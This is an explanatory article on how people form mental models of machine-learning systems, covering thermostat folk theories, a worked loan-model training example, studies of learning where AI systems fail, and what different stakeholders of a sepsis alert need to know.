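# How People Understand Machine-Learning Systems, and Why Learned Models Are Hard to Put into Human Terms

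## Mental models and learned systems

A mental model is the internal picture of a system that a person uses to predict what the system will do and explain what it did. Most drivers have a mental model of their brakes, and most loan applicants have one of how the bank decides. The term comes from psychology, and researchers in human-computer interaction adopted it in the 1980s to work out why some devices are easy to operate and others confuse their owners.

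The same question now arises for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, most credit scores and all chatbots built on language models are learned systems. A system's stakeholders are the people who build, run, use or check it, or are affected by its decisions, and each of them acts on some picture of it. A wrong picture can cause harm. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software leaves out of a shared project. Because of that belief, the user may send sensitive data to an outside company.

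### Models in the head

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Craik (1943) hypothesised that thinking is a kind of modelling. On his account, a person makes a prediction by translating an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasoning from those symbols to new ones, and then translating the new symbols back into events, or at least recognising the events when they come. An engineer can find out this way whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge and sending a train across.

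Craik thought machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers that looked nothing like the sea. It added up oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum rose and fell as the tide did at a given place. For Craik, the parts of a model have to relate to each other as the parts of its object do, but only in the respects that matter at the moment. He also saw that because a model is a different thing from what it models, it will break down somewhere, either by showing properties the real process lacks or by lacking ones it has.

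Later writers narrowed the idea to a person's picture of one particular device. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, defines a user's mental model as an understanding of what parts a system has, how it works and why it works that way. It adds that the user can "run" the model by imagining an action and predicting the result. The report distinguishes this from rote knowledge. Many users of one university computer system, for example, printed their files by typing two memorised lines of near-nonsense, which gave them no way to work out a command for a new task or explain why a command had the effect it did.

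### The designer's model and the user's

Real mental models are much messier than these definitions suggest. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), by the psychologist Norman, describes how people used calculators, text editors, cameras and other machines. Their models were incomplete, and they could run them in their heads only to a very limited extent. They forgot the details of devices they had not used for a while and confused similar ones. They also did extra physical work to reduce the thinking they had to do. Users of three types of calculator pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, although only one type needed clearing. Norman found this fairly sensible because one crude rule worked on every machine, so nobody had to remember which was which. Some people also allowed for their own mistakes. One woman wrote partial results on paper because she was afraid of accidentally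 wiping the calculator's memory.

Norman distinguished the device itself, which he called the target system, t, from two models of it. The conceptual model, C(t), is an accurate, consistent and complete account of the device that a designer, teacher or scientist works out. The mental model, M(t), is what the user actually has in mind, and researchers can discover it only by observing users and experimenting with them. Three years later, in *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) added the system image, which is everything about the system that the user encounters, including knobs, displays, error messages and manuals. The user never sees C(t) and builds M(t) from the system image alone, so a designer who wants the two models to agree has to convey C(t) through the image. Norman held the designer responsible for doing this.

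Norman found the controls on his own refrigerator misleading. It had two compartments and two controls, labeled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each control set the temperature of one compartment. He suspected that the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling unit, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Any change took 24 hours to show its effect, so working out the controls by trial and error was impractical. Two sentences on the instruction plate would have been enough to explain them correctly.

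### The thermostat as a valve

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986), the best-known study of an everyday mental model, gives some reason to doubt that a user is better off the closer M(t) comes to C(t), as Norman's scheme might suggest. Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, like the knob on a gas burner. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but correct and the valve theory wrong.

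On coming home to a cold house, a valve theorist turns the dial far past the temperature they want, to heat the place faster, while a feedback theorist would expect this to make no difference. Kempton's clearest valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties whom he calls Bill. Bill compared the dial to a car's gas pedal and believed that he himself kept the house at an even temperature by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. He described himself as ignorant about thermostats. When questioned, he came up with a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off at night, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits.

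Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that between 25% and 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. Of the 12 people he interviewed closely, two described the full theory and at least three described part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents thought that turning the thermostat all the way up would warm a cold house sooner, and between 24% and 46% of 43 students in Massachusetts said they would set it past the temperature they wanted. Kempton also had hourly thermostat records from houses in New Jersey, one of which showed the constant adjustment expected of a valve theorist, but he could not interview the residents.

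The valve theory is wrong, but it often works in practice. It implies that people should turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. A working thermostat ought to make that unnecessary, yet in many houses the outlying rooms do cool down, and turning up the dial helps. The theory also implies that a high setting gives quicker relief to someone coming in from the cold. In a sense it does, because walls, furniture and clothes are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature, and a spell of extra-warm air makes up for that. The theory's third implication, that a lower setting at night saves fuel, is true. One woman told Kempton that her husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, was sure that reheating the house each morning would use more fuel than the night had saved. He had a more accurate theory of the thermostat but was wrong about the fuel because he didn't also have a theory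 of how a warmer house loses more heat. The valve theory does lead people to make many needless adjustments, and they waste energy whenever they forget to turn the dial back down. Kempton concluded that a theory good for designing thermostats need not be a good one for using them.

He called both pictures folk theories, informal beliefs that people pick up from daily experience and from one another. The division into two may be too simple. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study that also looked for "timer" and "switch" theories, found distinct and inaccurate pictures of how home heating works. Some people barely act on any theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings in 47 flats for a year, and about a quarter of the households hardly touched the controls.

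Any heating engineer could have correctly explained their thermostats to Kempton's informants, but thermostats that learn are harder to explain. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 users of the Nest, which went on sale in 2011 and set its own heating schedule based on the changes people made to the temperature. One man turned the temperature down for a visiting pregnant daughter, and the Nest added the change to its schedule as though it were a habit. Others could not tell whether the device had finished learning, or how many adjustments it needed before it learned a new pattern. Most of those in charge of the thermostat were technically skilled, many of them software developers, so unfamiliarity with computers does little to explain their confusion. The manufacturer published no details of the algorithm. Its engineers presumably knew the learning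 procedure well, but they could know it without knowing what a particular Nest had learned from a particular household.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

A small loan model, with invented numbers, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a bank wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and has records of past loans. It gives the model two input features, the applicant's income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The model multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, adds a constant, and converts the resulting score into a probability of repayment, p:

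```
score = w1 × income + w2 × debt + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 1. Before training, w1, w2 and b are all zero, so every applicant gets 0.5.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is −ln(p) when the borrower repaid and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower defaulted. This loss is close to zero when the model gave a high probability to what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. After each past loan, the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For this model, each weight changes by the step size (here 0.1) times the error (the outcome, 1 for repayment or 0 for default, minus p) times the weight's feature.

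The first borrower in this example had an income of 4 and a debt of 2, and repaid. The model had predicted a 0.5 probability of repayment, for a loss of 0.69. The shift takes w1 to 0.2, w2 to 0.1 and b to 0.05, so the model would now give the same borrower a probability of 0.74, with a loss of 0.30. The weight on debt is now positive, so for the moment more debt raises an applicant's predicted chance of repaying, because the only borrower so far had debt and repaid. The second borrower had an income of 2 and a debt of 5, and defaulted. The model had predicted a 0.72 probability of repayment, for a loss of 1.28. The correction is large and lowers the weight on debt to −0.26.

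The program repeats this many times over thousands of loans until the weights settle, say at 0.6 for income and −0.9 for debt, with b at zero. The bank then keeps these values fixed and uses the model on new applicants. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 gets a score of 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2, which the model converts to a repayment probability of 0.77.

A loan manager writing a rule by hand might refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, send anyone less than a year in their job to a loan officer, and approve the rest. The manager would know the purpose of each line. The second might be there because a short work history is hard to verify, and if it causes trouble, the bank can change it and predict the effect. With the learned model, by contrast, nobody at the bank decided that debt should weigh one and a half times as much as income. The engineers chose the features, the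 loss, the step size and the records, and training produced the figure of −0.9 from those choices.

A model with two weights is still fairly easy to understand, since anyone can see from the weights that income raises the score and debt lowers it. A model with intermediate stages is much harder to understand. A larger loan model might take thirty features, compute a few dozen in-between numbers from them, compute further numbers from those, and then compute a score. The in-between numbers are the model's representations of the applicant. One of them might be 0.8 × income − 1.1 × debt + 0.3 × years at the same address, with any negative result set to zero. Training sets these weights too, also by lowering the loss. Nothing in the procedure requires the result to correspond to "financially stretched" or to any other idea a loan officer has. This is one source of opacity, the condition in which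 a given person cannot tell how or why a system produced its output. The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, and the particular behaviours emerge from that training.

### When nobody has the conceptual model

Norman's scheme starts from a designer who has a conceptual model of the system, C(t), and must convey it to users. The manager with the hand-written rule is in that position, as was the designer of Norman's refrigerator, even though that designer conveyed the model badly. The engineers of a large learned system have test results and a good conceptual model of the training procedure, but they often have no better way to find out what the trained system will do with a particular new case than to run it.

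The rest of the scheme still applies. Somebody designs a screen with a score out of 100 or a chat window, and users build a mental model from what they see. But no one has a correct account of the system to check that model against, and no one can tell from the weights where its error boundary lies, meaning the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Even in 1986, Norman thought it might be impossible to provide a coherent conceptual model for general-purpose systems, with their nearly unlimited users and uses, and few kinds of software are more general-purpose than a chatbot. Sanchez and colleagues add that current AI systems are adaptive, so a system may change while the user is still learning it.

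Researchers have nonetheless formed a conceptual model of one very small behaviour in a learned system. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, and in one of them found the few connections that determine whether the model ends a string in Python code with a single or a double quotation mark. Those connections could still do this task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed at it without them. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

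Users may not need an account of the internals. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that people work their refrigerator's controls without knowing any thermodynamics. They add that most people could probably predict how a large language model will answer when asked whether a post is about politics, even though its hundreds of billions of weights mean nothing to them. People already have a concept of politics, and the model's answers mostly agree with it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long advised designers to choose the mental model they want users to form and to convey it through the design. Designers of learned systems can still do this, but they have to derive that mental model from tests of how the system behaves, and it is only a guess for kinds of cases the tests didn't cover.

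## What makes a mental model accurate

Understanding a system can mean knowing what it will output for a given input, when that output will be wrong, or how the system arrives at it. A person can know one of these without the others, so a mental model can be right in one way and wrong in another. This is true whether a designer derives the mental model from tests or a user builds it from experience.

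### Outputs, errors and workings

Suppose a broker has watched the small loan model described earlier handle several hundred applications. The broker could become very good at predicting whom the bank will approve without seeing the formula or knowing how many borrowers later defaulted. A bank engineer who has the formula knows exactly how the model works and can calculate its output for any applicant. But the engineer can't tell from the formula which applicants the model gets wrong, because that depends on whether borrowers repay.

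Researchers use the term "simulatability" for a person's ability to predict a model's output on a new input. Anyone who knows how the loan model works can predict its output, but people have to predict a chatbot's answers without knowing how it produces them, as in Popowski and colleagues' example of posts about politics.

In a yes-or-no decision, anyone who knows the system's output and the right answer also knows whether the system is wrong. An experienced loan officer who expects the model to approve an applicant, and is sure the applicant will default, has predicted an error. People who can't judge the case themselves, which is often why they wanted advice, need another way to learn which cases the system gets wrong.

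Learning how a system works may not help people use it well. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter using an assistant that suggested next sentences. One group watched a video on how to use it. The other watched a longer video that also explained that a language model generates likely continuations, which the software filters before showing them. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. The second group scored better on questions about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters needed more corrections per word.

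The researchers had expected the opposite result, which they had found in a pilot with eight people. Their analysis of the accepted suggestions was exploratory, and their own ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone showed no difference between the groups. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that learning how a system works makes people careless, and better evidence that knowing this doesn't help them locate its errors. The planted mistakes did not come from the mechanism in the video, so nobody could have used the video to predict them.

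### Learning where a system fails

In the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), people couldn't see how the system worked and had no skill at the task, and the only thing they could learn was when the system made mistakes. The paper defines an error boundary as a function that takes an input and the model's output and returns true if the output is correct and false if it isn't. At its simplest, the user's mental model is another function that returns true or false, based on the features the user can see, which may differ from those the model uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient isn't taking the prescribed pills, a fact missing from the hospital's records, while the model may have test results the doctor hasn't read.

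In the experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a game in which they watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it, or press a "compute" button to do the task without Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned $0.04, accepting wrong advice cost $0.16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defective objects at random, so workers could not work out for themselves whether a recommendation was right. They could only notice which kinds of object Marvin got wrong, such as small circles.

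If Marvin is right 80% of the time, the average earnings per round are:

```
accept everything:        0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = $0
compute everything:                                   $0
know the error boundary:  0.8 × $0.04 + 0.2 × $0    = $0.032
```

A worker who always trusts Marvin earns no more than one who ignores Marvin, so workers profit only by knowing when to trust it. An adviser whose errors nobody can anticipate would have to be right 96% of the time to be worth as much as an 80% accurate adviser whose error boundary the worker knows. Some wrong mental models also cost more than others. If Marvin errs only on small circles, a worker who distrusts it on all small objects gives up 4 cents on each small square. A worker who distrusts it only on small red circles loses 16 cents on many of the small blue ones.

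Bansal and colleagues assigned 25 workers to each version of the game. On average, workers came closer to the best possible earnings as the rounds went on, but they often improved unevenly. In one worker's game, Marvin erred on small circles. After an early loss, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles only. After several losses on small blue circles, the worker learned to override those too, then made a mistake on a small red one, and only after that seemed to realise that colour was irrelevant. It took the worker until about round 45 to get past most of their mistakes, even though the error boundary was perfectly consistent and each object had only three visible features.

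Workers earned more when Marvin's errors were simpler, fitting one description with two conditions, such as "red and square", rather than either of two such descriptions, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Earnings generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because workers had more possible boundaries to consider. For a given number of features, though, earnings rose when a single description had more conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific, so earnings depend on how much Marvin's errors cover as well as how easy they are to learn.

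To test randomness, the researchers varied how reliably the description picked out Marvin's errors. In the version without randomness, Marvin was always wrong on objects that fitted the description and always right on the rest. In two other versions, Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted, and still always right on the rest. In these three versions, the share of workers choosing the best action rose towards 100% over the rounds, although more randomness made Marvin harder to trust. In the last version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

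The payoffs may partly explain that failure. With a 15% chance of error, accepting Marvin's advice is worth an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a worker who knew the boundary had little to gain over computing every time. The researchers also removed the worst-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying. This probably excluded some who tried and failed to learn, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

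Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to anticipate, and to avoid updates that add errors where users have learned to trust the system. They also explain why real error boundaries are rarely clean. A model may get unusual cases wrong because its general rule is kept simple, the outcome may be partly random, or the user may be unable to see the feature that separates successes from failures, so a regular boundary looks random. There is still little evidence on which kinds of boundary people can cope with. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors study published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

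### Errors in a real translation system

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, adapted the game to a real system, whose outputs are often partly right. Their 45 participants read English machine translations of spoken French, sentence by sentence, alongside the recordings. They could replace any sentence with a professional translation before a second program answered a multiple-choice question from the English text. A correct answer earned 12 points, reduced in proportion to the number of sentences replaced, so replacing one sentence out of four left 9 points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer lost 6 points. In 11 of the 16 passages, the machine translation contained an error serious enough to cause a wrong answer.

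On those numbers, someone who never replaced anything would finish with 5 × 12 − 11 × 6 = −6 points, and someone who replaced everything with zero. Participants averaged 45, so they had learned something useful. But if every passage had four sentences and at most one bad sentence, a perfect player would have scored 159, so participants were still far from knowing the error boundary.

How much participants learned depended on their French. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent ones did well from the start. Those with only basic French moved further from the best possible score over time because they replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. The groups had 13 to 18 people each, some of whom also saw transcripts or highlighted errors, so these differences are rough.

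People learned most readily from errors with visible signs, such as an incomplete or unnatural sentence, or a word that sounded like another. They had the most trouble with topic. The system was worse at sports than at science, but few participants seem to have connected topic with the errors, even though they knew every passage would be about one or the other. The pattern is simple to state, but a user can find it only by comparing results across many passages.

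### Language models and human ideas of difficulty

Most people come to a chatbot with expectations formed by dealing with other people. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, describes some of these expectations. People's errors tend to come at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. According to the essay, language models' errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics.

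Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked online respondents how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing the model's answer to one question did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs where it would, and collected 18,972 examples.

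People's generalisations were regular enough for BERT to predict quite well. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter, since a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would probably lower them. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it misled people about Llama-2 70B, a model of the time. After it correctly worked out how much of their income people save, respondents became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic problem wrong.

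This can make a more capable model give worse results in practice. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Users who try the first model correctly decide to use it only for arithmetic. Those who try the second conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

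Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. A model scores higher when people expect it to succeed on questions it gets right and to fail on questions it gets wrong. A factor, α, sets how much correctly expected failures count relative to correctly expected successes. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α). In Bansal's game, a wrong answer costs four times as much as a right one earns, so α is 4 and the threshold is 80%. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. It still led at 90%, but at 99% it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

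The reversal was small, and the expectations in this test were BERT's estimates rather than the judgments of people who had used the eight models. The scores at the 99% threshold are more useful as a measure of how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong, since they depend almost entirely on that doubt. A score of 0.38 means that people gave the models roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering questions the models got wrong, and this was true of all eight.

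The models in that study are long out of date, but later work has looked at the same habits of inference. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured people's use of an AI tool by how much they bid. It preregistered the prediction that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard ones, because errors on easy tasks are more surprising. It cites a finding by Raux and Dreyfuss that people give lower estimates of a system's accuracy after it fails an easy task. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), which reports four experiments, people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes. Their doubts could extend to other AI systems.

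How far such inferences are justified depends on how current models fail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers also calculated the chance that a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter score, while Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

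The stricter scores would be much lower if every try were independent. A model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time (0.978 to the sixteenth power), and one that was right 91.2% of the time would do so 23% of the time. The real scores are higher because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. But failing one question is only weakly related to failing its close variants. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, close to the 77.4% it would have scored if its failures on the four variants had been unrelated. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four.

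In Bansal's terms, these models have error boundaries that are only partly random. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. But these consistent errors are hard to learn because they don't fit any simple description based on what a user would notice. It also doesn't help much to conclude from one failure that the model can't do that kind of task. A user would often do better to expect a different model to fail the same question. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any failures.

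The errors do cluster at a coarser level, so the Schneier on Security essay is only partly right about current models. Misreading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers. But human experience is a poor guide to where the clusters are, because people tended to do worse on the types of task where models did better (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and had little trouble counting objects or reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development, so the failure rates are higher than a user would normally see, and the comparison with people is valid only for how the task types rank in difficulty.

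High accuracy also reduces the gain from knowing the boundary. With Bansal's payoffs and a model that is right 97.8% of the time, a worker who knew exactly when the model was wrong would earn about a third of a cent more per round than one who accepted everything (at 80% accuracy, the difference would be 3.2 cents). The worker would also see an error only about once in 45 rounds, which leaves very little to learn from. The boundary still matters a lot where a single mistake is serious enough, but users there would have to learn it from just as few errors.

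### Ways of measuring a mental model

Different research methods reveal different parts of a mental model. Interviews are the best way to find out how people think a system works and why they act as they do. Kempton needed them to distinguish people who held the valve theory from people who simply fiddled with the thermostat. But people may produce a theory because someone has asked for one, as Bill did in Kempton's interviews, and they may leave out what they don't notice. In Rismani and colleagues' interviews, participants talked about correcting or avoiding the assistant's mistakes. None described accepting a faulty suggestion and leaving it unchanged, although some appear to have done so, judging by the logs. A quiz about how a system works is easier to score, but a good score need not mean better oversight, as that experiment also showed.

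Researchers measure simulatability with prediction tasks, in which they show people new inputs and ask what the model will output. The result depends heavily on which inputs they choose. If a model is right 98% of the time, people who know the subject can predict 98% of its outputs by giving the right answers, without knowing where it fails. Researchers can prevent this by including more of the model's errors, as Han and colleagues did in their game, but people who learn from such a selection may conclude that the system is worse than it is.

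Another method is to ask people how accurate a system will be and pay them for close estimates. In the experiments behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants predicted how well an AI agent would do on rounds of 12 trivia questions. They tended to overestimate the agent relative to themselves. They also expected its different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. These estimates show whether people's overall confidence is right. But someone who correctly predicts nine right answers out of 12 may still not know which three will be wrong, and a user needs to know that when deciding whether to accept a particular answer. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about individual questions.

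Of these measures, reliance (whether people accept or override the system's output) is the closest to what matters in practice. Bansal's team and Han's team both scored it as regret, the difference between the best possible earnings and what the person earned. But regret also reflects people's attitude to risk and their grasp of the payoffs. The participants with basic French who replaced more and more sentences may have known as much about the translator's errors as before but become more afraid of the penalty.

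How researchers set up the choice also affects whether people rely on an algorithm. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) discusses a 2015 experiment in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, although the algorithm was more accurate on average. The participants chose only once and never learned how their choice turned out. In later studies, people chose many times and relied on the AI selectively, taking account of their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall accuracy.

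Even people who rely on an AI appropriately may not have a mental model of it. Steyvers and Kumar point out that they may be learning by trial and error, repeating whatever has worked, without forming any explicit idea of what the AI can do. Researchers could test this by giving them a kind of case they haven't seen before, where habit wouldn't help. Most experiments also last a single session, so they can't show whether people's mental models become more accurate over months of use.

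## What people in different roles believe and need to know

How accurate a mental model has to be, and about what, depends on the decisions a person makes with it. Suppose a hospital buys software that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software reads each patient's temperature, heart rate, blood tests and drug orders from the electronic record, estimates the risk of sepsis, and alerts the staff when the estimate passes a threshold. These are its results for 1,000 patients, with invented numbers:

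```
              sepsis    no sepsis    total
alert           40         160         200
no alert        10         790         800
total           50         950       1,000
```

### One alert and five people

The developer sees the code, the training records and the test results, and decides which outcome the model should predict, which features it may use and where to set the threshold. The sepsis alert caught 40 of the 50 cases, or 80%. But the model's features include drug orders, so it may partly be picking up that a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered antibiotics. If treatment had begun before the alert in 25 of the 40 cases, only 15 of the 200 alerts identified a case the staff had missed. A developer who doesn't realise that the model relies partly on doctors' suspicions will release a much less useful product than the tests suggest.

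The doctor or nurse sees the alert, perhaps with a score and a few contributing factors, and has to decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment. One dangerous mistake is to read the 80% as the chance that this patient has sepsis. That chance is 40 in 200, or 20%, and a doctor who believes it is 80% will give strong antibiotics to many people who don't need them. Another dangerous mistake is to assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis, since 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis never set one off.

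The patient may see only the consequences, such as an extra blood test or a nurse arriving in a hurry. Patients decide whether to accept treatment, whether to tell anyone they feel worse, and later whether to complain. A patient who assumes the computer will notice any change may keep quiet, which could be fatal for one of those 10.

The manager who bought the software saw the vendor's figures and the price, and has to decide how to staff it and whether to renew the contract. The manager's most likely error is to assume that results from another hospital will hold at this one. If sepsis is half as common here, and the software is just as good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 20% to about 11%. The manager also needs to account for staff time, since 200 alerts at 15 minutes each take 50 hours.

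The regulator sees test reports and other documents, and decides whether the vendor may sell the software and on what conditions. Averages can mislead a regulator badly. The software could catch 80% of cases overall while catching 38 of 45 in one group of patients and only 2 of 5 in another.

### Different questions about the same system

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses differences like these to argue that making a system transparent means giving each person the knowledge their role requires. This follows from his view, shared with the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that opacity is relative to a person.

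Zednik describes what people in different roles need to know about a bank's loan-risk system, using a list of roles from earlier research and a set of questions from the neuroscientist David Marr. Bank tellers who enter the data mostly need to know which inputs the system takes and which outputs it gives. A teller who types a date of birth in the wrong order will get a meaningless score. Engineers need to know how the system turns inputs into outputs, because they have to change it.

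According to Zednik, everyone else asks why the system does what it does, by which he means what its numbers correspond to in the world. None of these people needs to look inside the system. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An auditor has to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about them counted.

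Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. In the training photographs, the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned to recognise the weather instead. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network responds to the weather, and can know this without understanding any of its weights. A doctor likewise needs to know that the sepsis alert responds partly to drug orders. But the doctor also needs to know how often the alert is wrong, and knowing what it responds to isn't enough to work that out.

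### Knowledge and needs instead of job titles

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to sorting people by role or on a scale from novice to expert. "Consumers" of a medical model could be doctors or patients, who need very different things. Labels like this also tie needs to jobs, so that debugging becomes something only developers do, although a nurse or patient may be the first to notice an error. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they want. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge and three contexts in which people have it. For the sepsis alert, these might be:

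| Context | Formal knowledge (from study) | Instrumental knowledge (from using tools) | Personal knowledge (from experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How training reduces the loss | Practice with modelling software | A feel for which settings tend to work |
| The data's subject, here medicine | How sepsis develops | Practice with bedside monitors and their false alarms | Having had sepsis, or having watched patients get worse |
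| Wider surroundings | Research on unequal medical care | Familiarity with voice assistants and recommendation systems | A family's past treatment in hospitals |

They describe needs at three levels. The top level consists of the long-term goals of understanding the model and trusting it, which nobody achieves directly. The middle level consists of seven objectives: improving the model, checking that it complies with rules, deciding how to act on its output, justifying those actions to others, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the subject, and contesting a decision. The lowest level consists of five tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable or learning the model's general strengths and weaknesses. One task can serve several objectives. For example, finding discrimination in the sepsis alert would help a patient contest a decision and help a doctor decide how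 much weight to give the alert.

A nurse from the sepsis ward who becomes a patient there is a useful test of both schemes. She used the alert to make decisions at work, and now others use it to make decisions about her. Zednik assigns "why" questions to both roles, so his scheme does little to distinguish what she needs in each. But as a nurse she wanted to know whether alerts were generally worth a trip to the bedside, and as a patient she may want to know why nobody came when she felt ill. Zednik recognises that people in the same role differ in training and background, but leaves those differences aside. Suresh and colleagues' scheme describes her much better because it includes both her knowledge of sepsis and hospital alarms and the change in her objective, from acting on the output to contesting a decision.

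It also describes her better than the more recent scheme in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025), which rates the people affected by a model low on both subject and technical knowledge. Dhar and colleagues do allow for people with several roles, such as a developer who acts as a validator during an audit. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, many of whom had more than one of these roles. One had become an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker.

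Suresh and colleagues' framework is harder to apply because it is more detailed. Its nine combinations of knowledge and context, seven objectives and five tasks give 315 possibilities, before counting people with several kinds of knowledge. It has no rule for choosing an explanation for each. Neither framework takes much account of motive. A developer who audits their own model may know everything an auditor needs to know and still be reluctant to find faults.

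### What non-specialists believe

People form beliefs about a system whether or not anyone has worked out what they need to know. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) describes a six-week study in a university's human resources department. Screens outside four managers' offices showed estimates of how interruptible each manager was, on a scale from red to green. Statistical models trained on the managers' own hourly reports made these estimates from sound, typing and mouse movements, on-screen activity and nearby wireless access points. The researchers interviewed eight of the managers' staff, who had no technical training, five times. One group's screens also showed up to three of the features that contributed most to the current estimate.

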